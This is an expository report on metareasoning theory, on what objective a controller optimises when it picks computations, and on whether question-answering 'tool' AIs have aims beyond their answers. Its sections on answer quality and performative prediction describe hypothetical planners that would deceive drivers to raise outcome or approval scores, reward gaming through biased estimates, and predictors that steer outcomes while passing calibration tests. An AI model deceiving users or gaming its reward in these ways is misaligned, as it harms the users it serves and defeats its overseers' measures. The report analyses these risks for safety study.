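# What objective a metalevel controller optimizes when it selects computations

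## Choosing what to compute, and why the objective matters

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. A program that plays chess, plans a route or answers a question rarely has time to consider everything relevant to its problem, so a part of it called the metalevel controller must choose which calculations to run and when to stop and give an answer. The controller may be a hand-written rule (search eight moves deep, then stop) or a policy learned in training. AI researchers have worked on such controllers since the late 1960s, mostly to help programs make better decisions in limited computing time. Their theory also bears on the safety question of whether a system that only answers questions can have aims beyond its answers.

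### A route planner with a driver waiting

Suppose a driver in a parked car asks a route planner for the fastest way to the airport. There are three roads. The main road takes 40 minutes. The back road takes either 30 or 60 minutes, with equal probability, depending on traffic that the planner could work out from sensor data it already has. The coast road takes between 70 and 90 minutes. Without further computation, the planner should recommend the main road, because the back road takes 45 minutes on average.

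Now suppose the planner analyzes the back-road data first. Half the time it finds that the back road takes 30 minutes, which saves the driver ten, and half the time it finds that the road takes 60, which leaves the recommendation unchanged. The analysis therefore saves five minutes on average. It is worth running if it takes two seconds, but if the driver has to wait six minutes for it, it takes more time than it saves. The planner's estimate for the coast road is quite uncertain, but analyzing that road isn't worthwhile at any speed, because no result could change the recommendation.

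The object level covers reasoning and choices about the problem itself, such as which road to take, while the metalevel covers choices about what to compute, such as which road to analyze. A computation is any step of internal work whose result might change the object-level choice, such as scoring a road or simulating a line of play. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) make the same distinction for game-playing programs, where the object-level problem is to choose a move to execute and the metalevel problem is to choose which sequences of future moves to explore. They note that classical game programs explore in a fixed order to a set depth and prune the branches that cannot matter. Much of that work is wasteful, since a program can spend a long time on lines that are hopeless or entirely predictable.

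Hay and colleagues also distinguish this problem from the similar but better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide which lever to pull next. Every pull is a real action with real costs. A computation only simulates an action, and the resources it uses usually don't depend on how good that action is. For example, a chess program takes the same fraction of a second to examine a blunder as a winning move. Rules designed for bandits therefore unnecessarily avoid options with low estimates. They also don't include a decision to stop, which a metalevel controller needs. The idea of a question-answering tool depends on this difference between examining an action and taking it.

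### From Matheson and Good to Russell and Wefald

Hay and colleagues trace the idea of applying decision theory to the choice of computations to Matheson (1968), who noted that the metalevel problem could be stated and solved in these terms. Decision theory compares options under uncertainty by their expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is and the expectation averages over the possible outcomes. Matheson borrowed from Howard's 1966 information value theory, which values a piece of information before anyone has it by how much better the chooser would do on average with it than without it. A computation brings in no outside evidence, but the reasoner does not know its result beforehand, so the same calculation applies. The five minutes in the airport example is a value of this kind.

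I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 to control the search of a chess program this way. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve the metalevel problem optimally before they act. Type I rationality is the older ideal, in which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, regardless of how much computation it takes to find. A program that needed a century to choose a chess move could meet the Type I standard and still be useless.

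Several authors took up these ideas in the 1980s. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed them most fully in work published between 1988 and 1991. They formulated the metalevel problem as a sequence of decisions, with an explicit model of what each computation might reveal, and applied it to search in Othello. Hay and colleagues, including Russell, call the results encouraging. The central quantity is the value of computation, which is the expected gain in the utility of the final choice minus the utility lost to the time the computation takes.

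Type II rationality is a demanding standard because choosing computations perfectly also takes computation. Furcy (1999), summarizing the first chapter of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing* (1991), reports that it treats perfect management of deliberation as unrealistic and replaces it with bounded optimality. A bounded optimal program is the one whose behavior earns the most utility among all the programs that a given machine can run. The maximizing can then happen when the program is designed rather than when it runs, since the best program for a small machine may be a simple stopping rule that contains no estimate of utility. To say that a controller "maximizes" something can therefore mean that it computes and compares values as it runs, or only that its designer or a training process picked it because it scored well, and in either case one can ask what the score measures.

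### Tools, agents and the choices inside a tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organization that worked on the risks of advanced AI. A tool produces information and displays it for a person to use or discard, while an agent works out what to do and does it. His example of a tool was Google Maps. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that Google Maps as a whole has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change some settings and look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, since it isn't maximizing anything that a trick would increase.

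He also put the distinction as two sets of instructions, which the writer Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In both, the first step is to calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions would score well. Karnofsky held that programmers can separate the two steps in most or all modern software, and so can choose the tool's second step over the agent's. Watson, the question-answering system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, played as an agent, but it could instead have listed its top candidate answers with their scores.

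Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the behavior of Google Maps, as to any behavior. But he argued that the program is driven to calculate which route would minimize driving time, which differs from acting to minimize driving time. He seems right about this, since a planner that recommends a road doesn't also try to clear traffic from it.

The problem is that the first step, "calculate which action would maximize P", can require choices of its own. With three roads, a program can score every one. In a hard chess position, it cannot examine every line, so it must select some and decide when it has examined enough. The program runs the computations it selects without first showing the user a ranked list and waiting for approval, so its selections are not recommendations. A tool of this kind exactly fits Karnofsky's description of an agent, "calculate which action would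 maximize the parameter, then execute it", provided that the actions in question are computations.

Gwern reaches much the same point from machine learning, arguing that tools will lose ground to agents, partly because customers want things done and partly because a system that can choose its own operations gives better answers. To support the second reason, Gwern lists several groups of choices, starting with "actions internal to a computation". A neural network can choose which parts of an input to focus on, as attention mechanisms do when a translation system revisits the relevant words of a sentence. It can also choose how long to keep computing, taking more steps for hard inputs, and what to store in or retrieve from an external memory. Other groups cover the choice of training data, the design of the network and experiments in the outside world. Gwern also argues that an agent with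 enough data to learn where acting does not help can always do at least as well as a tool, because an agent that only communicates is a tool.

Gwern notes that a network trained only to reduce its error would spend as long as it could on every problem, so designers add a penalty for each further step. Training then pushes the network to minimize the sum of its error and the penalty. For a tool that allocates its own effort, this is a good answer to the claim that no parameter is being optimized. But nothing in that sum refers to the user's later conduct, the next question or who owns the processors. Choosing its own computations makes a tool an optimizer of something, but leaves open whether its objective extends beyond the current answer.

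Gwern would resist such a clean separation. The essay argues that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and that a system does better the more of them it can model and control. Its main example is Google Maps. Drivers follow the routes and so change the traffic, the resulting data flow back to the program, and the company presumably runs constant experiments on users to raise usage and advertising revenue. The essay therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent" with a hidden reward function. That is a fair description of the product, but it treats as one two things that can have different objectives. A routing calculation may rank routes by minutes alone while the company that revises it ranks versions of the product by revenue. If the company keeps whichever version brings in more revenue, its objective can shape the routing objective over time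 and may change the routing score itself, which one can only confirm by looking at the score.

### Preferences about the answer and preferences about the world

If a tool selects its own computations by maximizing an objective, what is that objective, and does it concern anything beyond the query? In this report, saying that a controller has a preference means only that its selections follow a ranking of outcomes, and does not imply that it has feelings.

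A query-scoped objective is one whose value depends only on the answer to the current query and the resources spent on it. The airport planner has such an objective if its score counts only the quality of the recommended route and the seconds of delay. A reader's comment in the online discussion *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* attributes a prosaic goal of this kind to Google Maps, which is to set the pixels on the user's screen so that they show the shortest route. The commenter describes the program as "hugely 'indifferent'" between states of the world that do not change those pixels.

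A world-directed preference ranks states of the world beyond the answer to the current query, such as who holds computing power or which queries come next. A planner would have such a preference if it scored its recommendations by their effect on citywide congestion, or if its score rose when drivers asked it easier questions.

An objective that is indifferent to the rest of the world gives no reason either to change it or to leave it alone. If a change elsewhere would improve the answer, a query-scoped objective therefore favors that change. This makes it important to distinguish a final preference, which is for something for its own sake, from an instrumental preference, which is for something only because it helps achieve something else. For example, a controller might prefer more processors to fewer. We can test which kind of preference this is by holding the answer and its delay fixed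 and varying only the number of processors. If the preference disappears, it was instrumental. If it remains, the controller has a final preference about the world, and its objective was never query-scoped.

The two distinctions are independent. A planner's preference for analyzing the back road before the coast road is instrumental and concerns only the query. Its preference for a faster machine, because it would find the route sooner, is also instrumental but concerns the world. Karnofsky's remark that a tool has no overarching "want" is about final preferences. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom warns that a powerful search process might plan to acquire more computing resources, which would be an instrumental preference. A tool could therefore fit Karnofsky's description and still pose the risk Bostrom describes.

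Russell and Wefald's theory leaves open whether a metalevel controller has a query-scoped or a world-directed objective. In Furcy's summary, metareasoning is domain-independent, because the controller needs only the expected utilities of object-level decisions, not what those decisions are about. Liu (1999), who summarizes the third chapter of the book, records a further assumption that the utility of a state of the world depends only on the part of it outside the machine. Computation therefore has only instrumental value in the theory, but the theory doesn't specify how much of the external world the utility function covers. A programmer could supply a function that covers only the minutes one driver will spend on one journey, which would give the controller a query-scoped objective, or one that covers congestion across the city, which would give it a world-directed objective. The controller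 would choose computations by the same rule in both cases. The objective of any particular tool therefore depends on what its benefit term counts as a better answer, how it penalizes delay, how many queries the sum runs over, and whether it can choose anything besides computations.

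## How the value of a computation is derived from the value of actions

In the airport example, analyzing the back road was worth five minutes because it might change the recommendation. Russell and Wefald generalized this reasoning into a formula that derives the value of a computation from the utility of actions in the world. The steps of the derivation matter here because they show whether the metalevel introduces any preference of its own. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) restates them in detail, and Liu records them briefly.

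### From the utility of states to the value of a computation

At any moment the system can take one of several external actions, written A, or run one of several computations, written S. [A] is the state of the world that would result from taking A now, and [S] is the state that would result from running S now. A utility function U gives each state a number. The default action, α, is the external action that currently looks best and that the system would take if it stopped computing. For the route planner, α is taking the main road. If utility is minus the number of minutes until the driver arrives, then U([α]) is −40.

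Russell and Wefald assume that the system can determine which state each external action leads to, but may need further computation to evaluate that state. A chess program, for example, can work out exactly where the pieces will stand after a move without yet being able to determine whether that arrangement favors it.

Running a computation also leads to a new state of the world, if only because time passes and the contents of the machine's memory change. A computation therefore has a utility on the same scale as an action. Its net value is the difference between running it and taking the default action at once:

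V(S) = U([S]) − U([α])

This leaves the problem of finding U([S]), since a computation by itself doesn't bring the driver any closer to the airport. The answer depends on what the system does afterwards. After a complete computation, the system immediately commits to an external action. If α(S) is that action, and [S, α(S)] is the state that results from running S and then taking it, the value becomes:

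V(S) = U([S, α(S)]) − U([α])

Suppose analyzing the back road takes six minutes. Half the time, the driver then takes the back road and arrives 36 minutes after asking; otherwise, the driver takes the main road and arrives after 46. The average is 41 minutes, so the expected value of the analysis is −41 − (−40), or −1. If the analysis takes two seconds, the average is just over 35 minutes and the value is almost +5.

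A partial computation leaves the system to choose again between acting and computing. Schut and Wooldridge use the example of a chief executive who is about to close some factories. She might first run a coarse simulation and, if the results are unclear, run a more detailed one before she decides. To value the coarse simulation, one has to average over what she might do next. If T is a further sequence of computations, P(T) is the probability that the system will run it, and α(T) is the action it ends in, then:

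U([S]) = the sum, over every possible T, of P(T) × U([S, T, α(T)])

Each term on the right is again the utility of a state in which the system has taken an external action, but later and after more computation. No matter how many computations the system performs, they contribute value only through which action it finally takes and when.

The ideal controller repeatedly runs whichever computation has the highest expected net value. When no computation has a positive expected net value, it takes the default action, which earlier computations may have changed. A real program can't evaluate every possible continuation, so Russell and Wefald's programs treat each computation as if it were the last.

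### Separating the benefit from the delay

So far the cost of computing is hidden inside U, because the state [S, α(S)] includes the fact that the driver left late. Russell and Wefald bring it into the open by defining the intrinsic utility of an action, written I(A) here, as the utility it would have if the system took it immediately. The utility of taking A after running S is then the intrinsic utility minus a cost:

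U([S, A]) = I(A) − C(A, S)

If a delay costs the same whichever action follows it, the cost no longer depends on A. If a computation also affects the world only by taking up time, the cost depends only on how long the computation runs. Russell and Wefald write this as TC(|S|), where |S| is the duration of S and TC is the time cost. Since the system can take the default action without delay, U([α]) is simply I(α). Putting these into the formula for a complete computation gives:

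V(S) = I(α(S)) − I(α) − TC(|S|)

The first two terms form the benefit, usually written Δ(S), so the value of a computation is its benefit minus its time cost, Δ(S) − TC(|S|). The six-minute analysis has an expected benefit of 5 and a time cost of 6, so its value is −1, as before.

Separating benefit from time cost doesn't give the controller a second goal of saving effort, because both terms come from the same function U. The time cost is the utility that the driver loses by leaving later. If the driver had to wait ten minutes for a friend anyway, six minutes of computing would have no time cost, and the controller should run the analysis.

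### Working with estimates

The planner can't know the benefit of an analysis before running it, since it would then have no need to run it. Russell and Wefald therefore replace each utility by an estimate, which is the expected utility of the action given the evidence from all the computations so far. A new computation adds evidence and produces a new set of estimates, one for each action. Before running it, the controller has only a probability distribution over what those new estimates will be, which its designer can obtain from statistics on past computations. The expected benefit is:

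E[highest new estimate] − E[new estimate of α]

The controller then subtracts a penalty for the time spent computing. The second term uses the new estimate of the default action, which matters when a computation shows that this action is worse than expected. Suppose the planner checks the main road and finds an accident that makes the trip 70 minutes long. It switches to the back road, which takes 45 minutes on average. The estimated time for the best route has risen from 40 minutes to 45, but the check has saved the driver 25 minutes, because without it the driver would have spent 70 on the main road.

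When a computation can change the estimate of only one action, and that action isn't the current default, the formula becomes much simpler. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives it for a game-playing program that is considering whether to look further into one possible move:

E[Δ(S)] = ∫ p(x) (x − α) dx, taken over all x greater than α

In this formula, α is the estimated value of the current best move, x is the new value that the computation might give the other move, and p(x) is the probability density of that result. Results below α contribute nothing because the program would keep its current choice. In the airport example, α is −40. The back road's value has a one-half probability of rising to −30, an improvement of 10 over α, and otherwise falls to −60, which contributes nothing. The expected benefit is therefore 5. The coast road's possible values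 all lie between −90 and −70, below α, so the expected benefit is zero.

Russell uses this to discard whole branches of a game tree. If no change in a position's estimated value could alter which move looks best, the program can ignore that position and everything below it. In a test with the board game Othello, his program won six of eight games against a standard search six moves deep. It examined 76,371 positions in these games, while the standard search examined 4,640,323. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the difference came from which positions they examined. Eight games are few, and Russell calls the results preliminary, but a sixtyfold difference in positions examined is hard to attribute to luck.

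### A "real utility" for search steps

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) describe search steps as decisions "in the same sense as actions in the world". They define the value of a step as a real utility, whereas other measures in the literature use a "quasi-utility". They conclude that one can compute this value directly from a model of the base-level problem-solver (the part of the program that chooses moves).

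Instead of deriving a computation's value from the value of actions, a designer can invent a score for it. An early example is TEIRESIAS, which was built on top of MYCIN, a medical program that advised doctors on infectious diseases by applying a large set of rules. TEIRESIAS gave values to these rules and used them to decide which rule to apply next. According to Schut and Wooldridge, TEIRESIAS used the values to compare possible steps, but not to describe what the steps would lead to. A high value therefore didn't have to mean that applying the rule would improve the diagnosis. A designer could also score computations by how much uncertainty they remove. A route planner with this score would analyze the coast road because its travel time is uncertain by twenty minutes, although no result could make it the best road.

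With a real utility, the metalevel values a computation only by how much it would contribute to utility as the object level defines it. In the terms of the previous section, every preference for one computation over another is instrumental. Two computations that lead to the same action at the same moment have equal value, even if one is more elegant than the other. This depends on the assumption, recorded by Liu, that utility concerns only the part of the world outside the machine. If U also depended on the state of the machine's memory, computing could have value for its own sake.

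The claim is about a definition, but working programs depart from it somewhat. For the Othello games, Russell adjusted the penalty for time separately for each search depth until his program played at least as well as its opponent. This was a reasonable way to make the comparison fair, but it means he chose the penalty himself rather than deriving it from the utility of winning. Only the benefit term came from the object level's evaluation of positions.

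Designers can also add to the objective when they train a controller. Hay's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Metalevel Control*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behavior to increase a numerical reward, to train a controller for a search program that plays the board game Hex. The controller outperformed a standard hand-designed rule when the number of computations was small. The thesis also describes a way to give the metalevel "shaping rewards", additional rewards during training that make useful behavior easier to learn. These rewards are harmless if the policy that scores best with them also scores best without them. Otherwise, the trained controller's objective no longer comes entirely from the object level.

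### The metalevel as a decision process

Russell and Wefald's formula for partial computations includes P(T), the probability that the system will go on to run a particular sequence of computations. This probability depends on the controller's later choices, which the formula is supposed to determine. Hay and colleagues address this circularity by treating the whole course of deliberation as a single Markov decision process, a standard model in which a decision maker moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects a reward at each step.

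In Hay and colleagues' version, the object-level options have unknown utilities U₁ to Uₖ, and each computation is a random variable statistically related to these utilities. The state is the list of results so far, which starts out empty. In each state, the controller can run another permitted computation or stop. If it runs a computation, it receives a reward of −c, where c is a fixed penalty, and the result joins the list. If it stops, the process ends and it receives max μᵢ(s), the highest expected utility of any option, where μᵢ(s) is the expected utility of option i given the results in state s.

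A policy is a rule that assigns a choice to every state. In their Theorem 4, Hay and colleagues show that the total expected reward of any policy π has a simple form:

V(π) = E[−cN + max μᵢ(S_N)]

N is the number of computations the policy runs before it stops, which varies with their results, and S_N is the state in which it stops. The controller therefore maximizes the expected quality of the final choice minus the expected total cost of the computations. This is Russell and Wefald's benefit minus time cost, except that it covers a complete course of deliberation and counts the full value of the final choice, not only the improvement over the default. Since the default's value is fixed at the start, counting the full value doesn't change which policy is best.

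Theorem 5 limits how much computing such a controller will do:

E[N] ≤ (1/c) × (E[max Uᵢ] − max μᵢ(s))

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the value of perfect information, which is how much better the controller would do on average if it knew the utility of every option before choosing. The limit holds because an optimal policy does at least as well as stopping immediately, and its final choice can't be better on average than one made with perfect information. The utility it loses by computing therefore can't exceed, on average, the difference between the two. Hay and colleagues add that any policy with an infinite expected number of computations has a value of minus infinity, so the optimal policy stops with probability one.

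This limit applies to the average, and a single course of deliberation can go well beyond it. Hay and colleagues give the example of choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Each computation simulates one trial of the second option. Only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters for the choice, and if the penalty for each computation is small enough, the optimal policy continues while this difference is −1, 0 or 1. By chance, the results can keep returning to a tie. The controller then faces the same choice as at the start, because past penalties don't affect it, and so it continues. An optimal controller can thus incur a total penalty greater than the value of the decision, although this becomes exponentially less likely as the sequence grows longer.

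Theorem 5 implies that a controller with this objective would use only a finite amount of computation on a single question, even with access to unlimited computing power, provided that the objective deducts a positive amount c for each computation. The limit depends on the stakes and grows without bound as c approaches zero. The theorem doesn't cover the case where c is zero.

Hay and colleagues also prove that the value of examining one option can depend on the others in ways that rule out any fixed ranking of what to examine first. In their example, the first option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. The controller can learn the exact value of the first or second option, but each examination subtracts 0.2 from its final payoff. If the third option is worth 0, the controller should examine the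 first option first, because it would otherwise choose the second and the first might turn out to be better. If the third is worth 1, the controller should start with the second, because the third is a good alternative if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25. A controller that assigned a fixed value to each computation could not behave correctly in both cases, even though the first two options are unchanged. This fits the claim that a computation's value comes only from the decision it informs.

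### A worked example with two options

The theorems are easier to follow in an example small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a program must choose between options A and B, where a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth 0. Option A succeeds with a known probability of 0.5. Option B's success rate is unknown, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The program can simulate trials of B, and each simulated trial subtracts c from its total utility.

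Before any trials, B's expected success rate is also 0.5, so the choice is worth 0.5 whichever option the program picks. After s successes in n trials, B's expected rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the first trial succeeds, the estimate for B rises to 2/3 and the program picks B. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the program picks A, whose expected rate is still 0.5. Both results are equally likely, so the expected value of the choice after one trial is the average of 0.667 and 0.5, or 0.583. This is 0.083 higher than with no trials, so the first trial is worth running by itself only if c is below 0.083.

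The second trial has no benefit by itself. If the first trial was a success, another success would raise the estimate for B to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, which only ties with A. The program has no reason to switch in either case, so the second trial's net value as a complete computation is −c. The same is true if the first trial was a failure. A controller that treated every computation as its last would therefore always stop after one trial.

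But the second trial can be worth running as a partial computation. After a first success, the second trial has a one-in-three chance of failing, which would bring the estimate back to 0.5. A third trial would then have a benefit of 0.05, by the same reasoning as for the first. The plan "run a second trial, and a third only if the second fails" has an expected benefit of 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, and an expected cost of 4c/3. At c = 0.01 the cost is about 0.0133, so the plan is worth following.

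After n trials, the benefit of one more is at most 0.25/(n + 3), which it reaches when B's estimate is exactly 0.5. This maximum falls with each trial, and after 22 trials it is 0.25/25, or 0.01. Hay and colleagues prove that stopping is optimal if no single further computation would have a benefit greater than its cost, now or in any state that the controller could still reach. If the cost c of a trial is 0.01, the optimal policy therefore runs at most 22 trials. In general, the limit is 0.25/c − 3, so if c is 0.1, the program should choose without running any.

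Because the limit makes the problem finite, one can find the exact policy by working backward from the 22nd trial. At c = 0.01, the optimal policy starts with two trials. It picks B if both succeed and A if both fail. If they disagree, it runs two more and applies the same rule to them. If those also disagree, it runs a fifth trial and follows the result. The policy averages 2.8 trials and never runs more than five, far fewer than the limit allows. Its final choice has an expected value of 0.605, and subtracting the average of 0.028 for trials gives a total value, in the sense of Theorem 4, of 0.577. Choosing immediately would give 0.5, and stopping after one trial would give 0.573.

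Perfect information about B's success rate would be worth 0.125. Half the time the rate is above 0.5 and averages 0.75, and the rest of the time the program picks A, so the overall expectation rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The optimal policy's benefit of 0.105 lies between the 0.083 from a single trial and the 0.125 from perfect information. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) bases a learning method on this relationship. The method estimates the benefit of a computation as a weighted mixture of its benefit if the program stopped right afterwards and the benefit of perfect information, and the program learns the weights.

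In this example, Uᵢ is an option's actual success or failure, not its success rate, so perfect information in Theorem 5 means knowing more than the rates. A program that knew in advance whether A and B would succeed could succeed three times out of four, so the gap is 0.25 and the theorem's upper bound on the average number of trials is 25. The optimal average is only 2.8, so although the theorem guarantees that the controller will stop, the bound isn't a good estimate of when.

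### What U covers, and whose estimate of it counts

In both Russell and Wefald's derivation and the decision process, the metalevel takes its utility from the object level. But a controller can only estimate that utility, which matters when the estimates are biased. In Callaway and colleagues' version of the decision process, the reward for stopping is again the expected utility of the best choice according to the controller's current beliefs. They note that this reward has the same average as the true reward from the environment if the agent's model is unbiased.

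Suppose, however, that the simulator in the two-option example overstates how often B succeeds. Each additional trial then tends to raise the estimate for B, and with it the reward for stopping, even when A is the better choice. A controller trained on this reward could learn to run more trials because they raise the estimate, without choosing any better. To make the controller optimize the real utility of its decisions, a designer would have to train it on actual outcomes or make sure the estimates are accurate.

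The theory also leaves open how much of the world U covers. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) develops a parallel account of the value of computation, based on comprehensive value, the utility attributed to "the state of an agent in the world". Comprehensive value depends on the problem at hand, the best default action and the stakes of the decision. This definition is broad enough to apply both to a program that only has to name the right answer and to one that is responsible for a hospital.

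Callaway and colleagues apply the same method to both kinds of problem. In one problem, which has a query-scoped objective, a program predicts which of two outcomes will occur, such as whether a stock will go up or down. It receives 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, minus the cost of its deliberation. In another, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, and she has time to run only some of the simulations that would help. U includes the cost of the evacuations and the expected cost of failing to evacuate cities that suffer major damage, so it ranks states of the world, not just the text of a recommendation.

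A metalevel controller's objective can extend far into the future, even though its decision process ends when it stops computing and it receives no further reward. This is because the utility of the final choice can include that choice's long-term consequences. When the object-level problem involves a series of actions, Callaway and colleagues define U as the expected sum of all the rewards that the agent will obtain by following its chosen plan. Similarly, a route planner that makes one recommendation and then stops could have a utility function that includes the recommendation's effect on next month's traffic. Its metalevel controller would then choose computations partly for their effect on that traffic.

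## What counts as a better answer

The benefit term is the expected improvement in the final choice, so it depends on what makes one choice better than another. In Russell and Wefald's theory, the choice is an external action, and U ranks the states of the outside world that actions lead to. For a tool, the external action is giving an answer. The driver then reads the answer, may or may not believe it, drives somewhere, and arrives at some time. A designer has to decide where in this sequence to measure quality.

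There are three obvious ways to measure how good an answer is. On the criterion reading, the answer itself is scored against a standard fixed in advance, such as whether the recommended route is the fastest. On the outcome reading, the score depends on what happens to the user who acts on the answer, such as when the driver arrives. On the approval reading, it depends on the user's opinion of the answer, such as a rating. The airport example has not required a distinction between criterion and outcome so far, because it assumed that the driver follows the recommended route exactly, so the route's travel time was the same as the driver's.

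### One query under three readings

Suppose the driver has a flight to catch and check-in closes in 50 minutes. As before, the main road takes 40 minutes and the back road is equally likely to take 30 or 60. The main road has a confusing interchange, and the planner can describe the right exit by its number or by a landmark. Half of all drivers always find the exit by its number but go wrong 40 percent of the time with a landmark, and the reverse is true for the other half. A wrong exit adds 15 minutes, so a driver who takes one misses the flight.

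Drivers also rate the recommendation before setting off. Half already believe that one road is faster, and half believe that the other is. They approve of 90 percent of the recommendations that agree with their belief and 50 percent of those that disagree, but they follow every recommendation.

The planner has time for only one computation. It can analyze the back-road traffic, review the driver's past trips to learn which kinds of directions work, or review the driver's past comments to learn which road the driver believes is faster. The table below shows the benefits of each computation. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

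| Computation | Criterion: minutes saved on the recommended route | Outcome: added chance of catching the flight | Approval: added chance of a good rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze back-road traffic | 5 | 10 points | 0 |
| Review past trips | 0 | 20 points | 0 |
| Review past comments | 0 | 0 | 20 points |

Under the criterion reading, the planner analyzes the traffic and has to model only roads and traffic, because nothing about the driver can change which road is faster. Under the outcome reading, it must also model the driver's deadline and likely mistakes. Without any computation, the driver has an 80 percent chance of catching the flight. Analyzing the traffic raises this to 90 percent, because half the time the planner can avoid the interchange, but reviewing past trips raises it to 100 percent. Under the approval reading, the planner reviews the comments and recommends whichever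 road the driver already prefers. The driver gives the rating before encountering any traffic, so the traffic doesn't affect the score.

Drivers who use the approval planner catch their flights only 65 percent of the time, less often than if the planner had computed nothing. Half of them think the back road is better, and the planner sends them there without checking it. Collecting the rating after the journey would help, since a driver who missed a flight would probably complain. But the driver still wouldn't know how long the other road would have taken. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes a similar weakness in people's ratings of language models, since raters are easily fooled by answers that are fluent but wrong or beyond their knowledge.

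### Which readings stay within the query

To test whether a reading is query-scoped, we can hold the answer and computing time fixed and vary what happens afterwards. If the airline delays the flight, the outcome score rises. If the driver is in a better mood, the approval score may rise. Neither event changes the criterion score, which depends only on the text of the answer and facts about the roads. The criterion reading is therefore query-scoped by construction, while the other two rank states of the world beyond the answer.

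This needn't make the outcome planner dangerous. If it can only choose a route and a description, most of its influence comes from giving directions the driver can follow. But its objective doesn't distinguish between helpful and misleading wording. If the driver tends to dawdle, the planner could raise the outcome score by saying that check-in closes in 40 minutes. The approval planner could raise its score by reporting that the driver's favorite road takes 30 minutes, whether or not it does. Both objectives therefore give a planner a reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky's view that a route planner has no such reason is right for a planner scored on the route.

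A designer can turn approval into a fixed criterion by training a model to predict users' ratings, freezing it, and using it to score the text of each answer. The score then no longer depends on what the actual user thinks. This narrows the scope of the objective but doesn't make it a better standard, because the frozen model still gives higher scores to whatever past raters liked.

### Answers that change what they predict

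The criterion reading assumes that the answer doesn't affect the facts that determine its score. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions "performative" if they influence the outcome they aim to predict, and its examples include traffic forecasts, recommendations and stock prices. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out that a forecast of clear traffic on a road can make itself false, because drivers switch to that road.

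Suppose a thousand drivers ask the planner at once which road to the airport is faster. The back road takes 30 minutes if none of them use it and 50 if they all do, while the main road takes 40 regardless. If the planner tells them all that the back road is faster, they all take it and it takes 50 minutes, so the answer is false. If it tells them that the main road is faster, the back road stays empty and takes 30 minutes, so that answer is false too. A single driver would add only about a second to the back road, so the problem comes from giving the same answer to many people.

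The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that effects like this made economic forecasting hopeless. According to *Past and Future*, three scholars replied that some forecast will match the outcome it causes if outcomes vary continuously with forecasts. In the example, suppose that all the drivers choose the back road if the planner announces 30 minutes, none do if the planner announces 50, and the share falls evenly in between. If the planner announces 40 minutes, half of them take the back road and the trip takes 40 minutes. But if all of them take it when the announced time is below 40 minutes and none do otherwise, no announcement is correct.

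To find the correct announcement, the planner has to model how drivers will respond to it, so the criterion reading needs the same kind of knowledge about users as the outcome reading. This is fairly manageable for traffic. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a model should be able to predict actual travel times on an alternative route because historical data is plentiful, and that drivers and forecasters aren't adversaries.

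Credit scoring is a harder case, because a forecast of default can fulfill itself. In an example from the 2020 paper, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose the applicant would default half the time at the ordinary rate and 95 percent of the time at the high rate, and the bank charges the high rate if the forecast is above 80 percent. A forecast of 50 percent and a forecast of 95 percent would each match the probability of default it leads to.

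The two forecasts don't score equally, however. A common penalty for forecasts is logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. In base 2, the average loss is 1 for the 50 percent forecast and 0.29 for the 95 percent forecast. A model that maximizes its accuracy would choose the forecast that ruins the applicant, because ruin is easier to predict.

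Researchers in this field distinguish two targets for training, which differ on exactly this point. A performatively stable model makes the best predictions for the data that its own use produces, taking those data as given. Both credit forecasts are stable in this sense. A performatively optimal model minimizes performative risk, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes as a measure of performance that allows for the model's effect on future data. Only the 95 percent forecast is optimal. Performative risk has the form

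PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where θ is the model, ℓ is the loss, and D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes once people act on the model's predictions. The model affects its score through the predictions, as any forecaster does, and also through the outcomes. The effect through the outcomes is what takes the objective beyond the query.

A good record of accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of calibration, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. The paper adds that such predictions aren't always desirable, since a predictor can perform better by steering what people do.

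Even without steering, a criterion that picks the best answer for each user can leave users worse off as a group. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions Braess's paradox, in which drivers who each take their fastest route all end up with longer journeys than if some had been sent another way. Critics regularly accuse navigation apps of causing this, especially in Los Angeles. An objective limited to one query leaves out the delay its answer causes other drivers.

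### What YouTube's recommenders optimized

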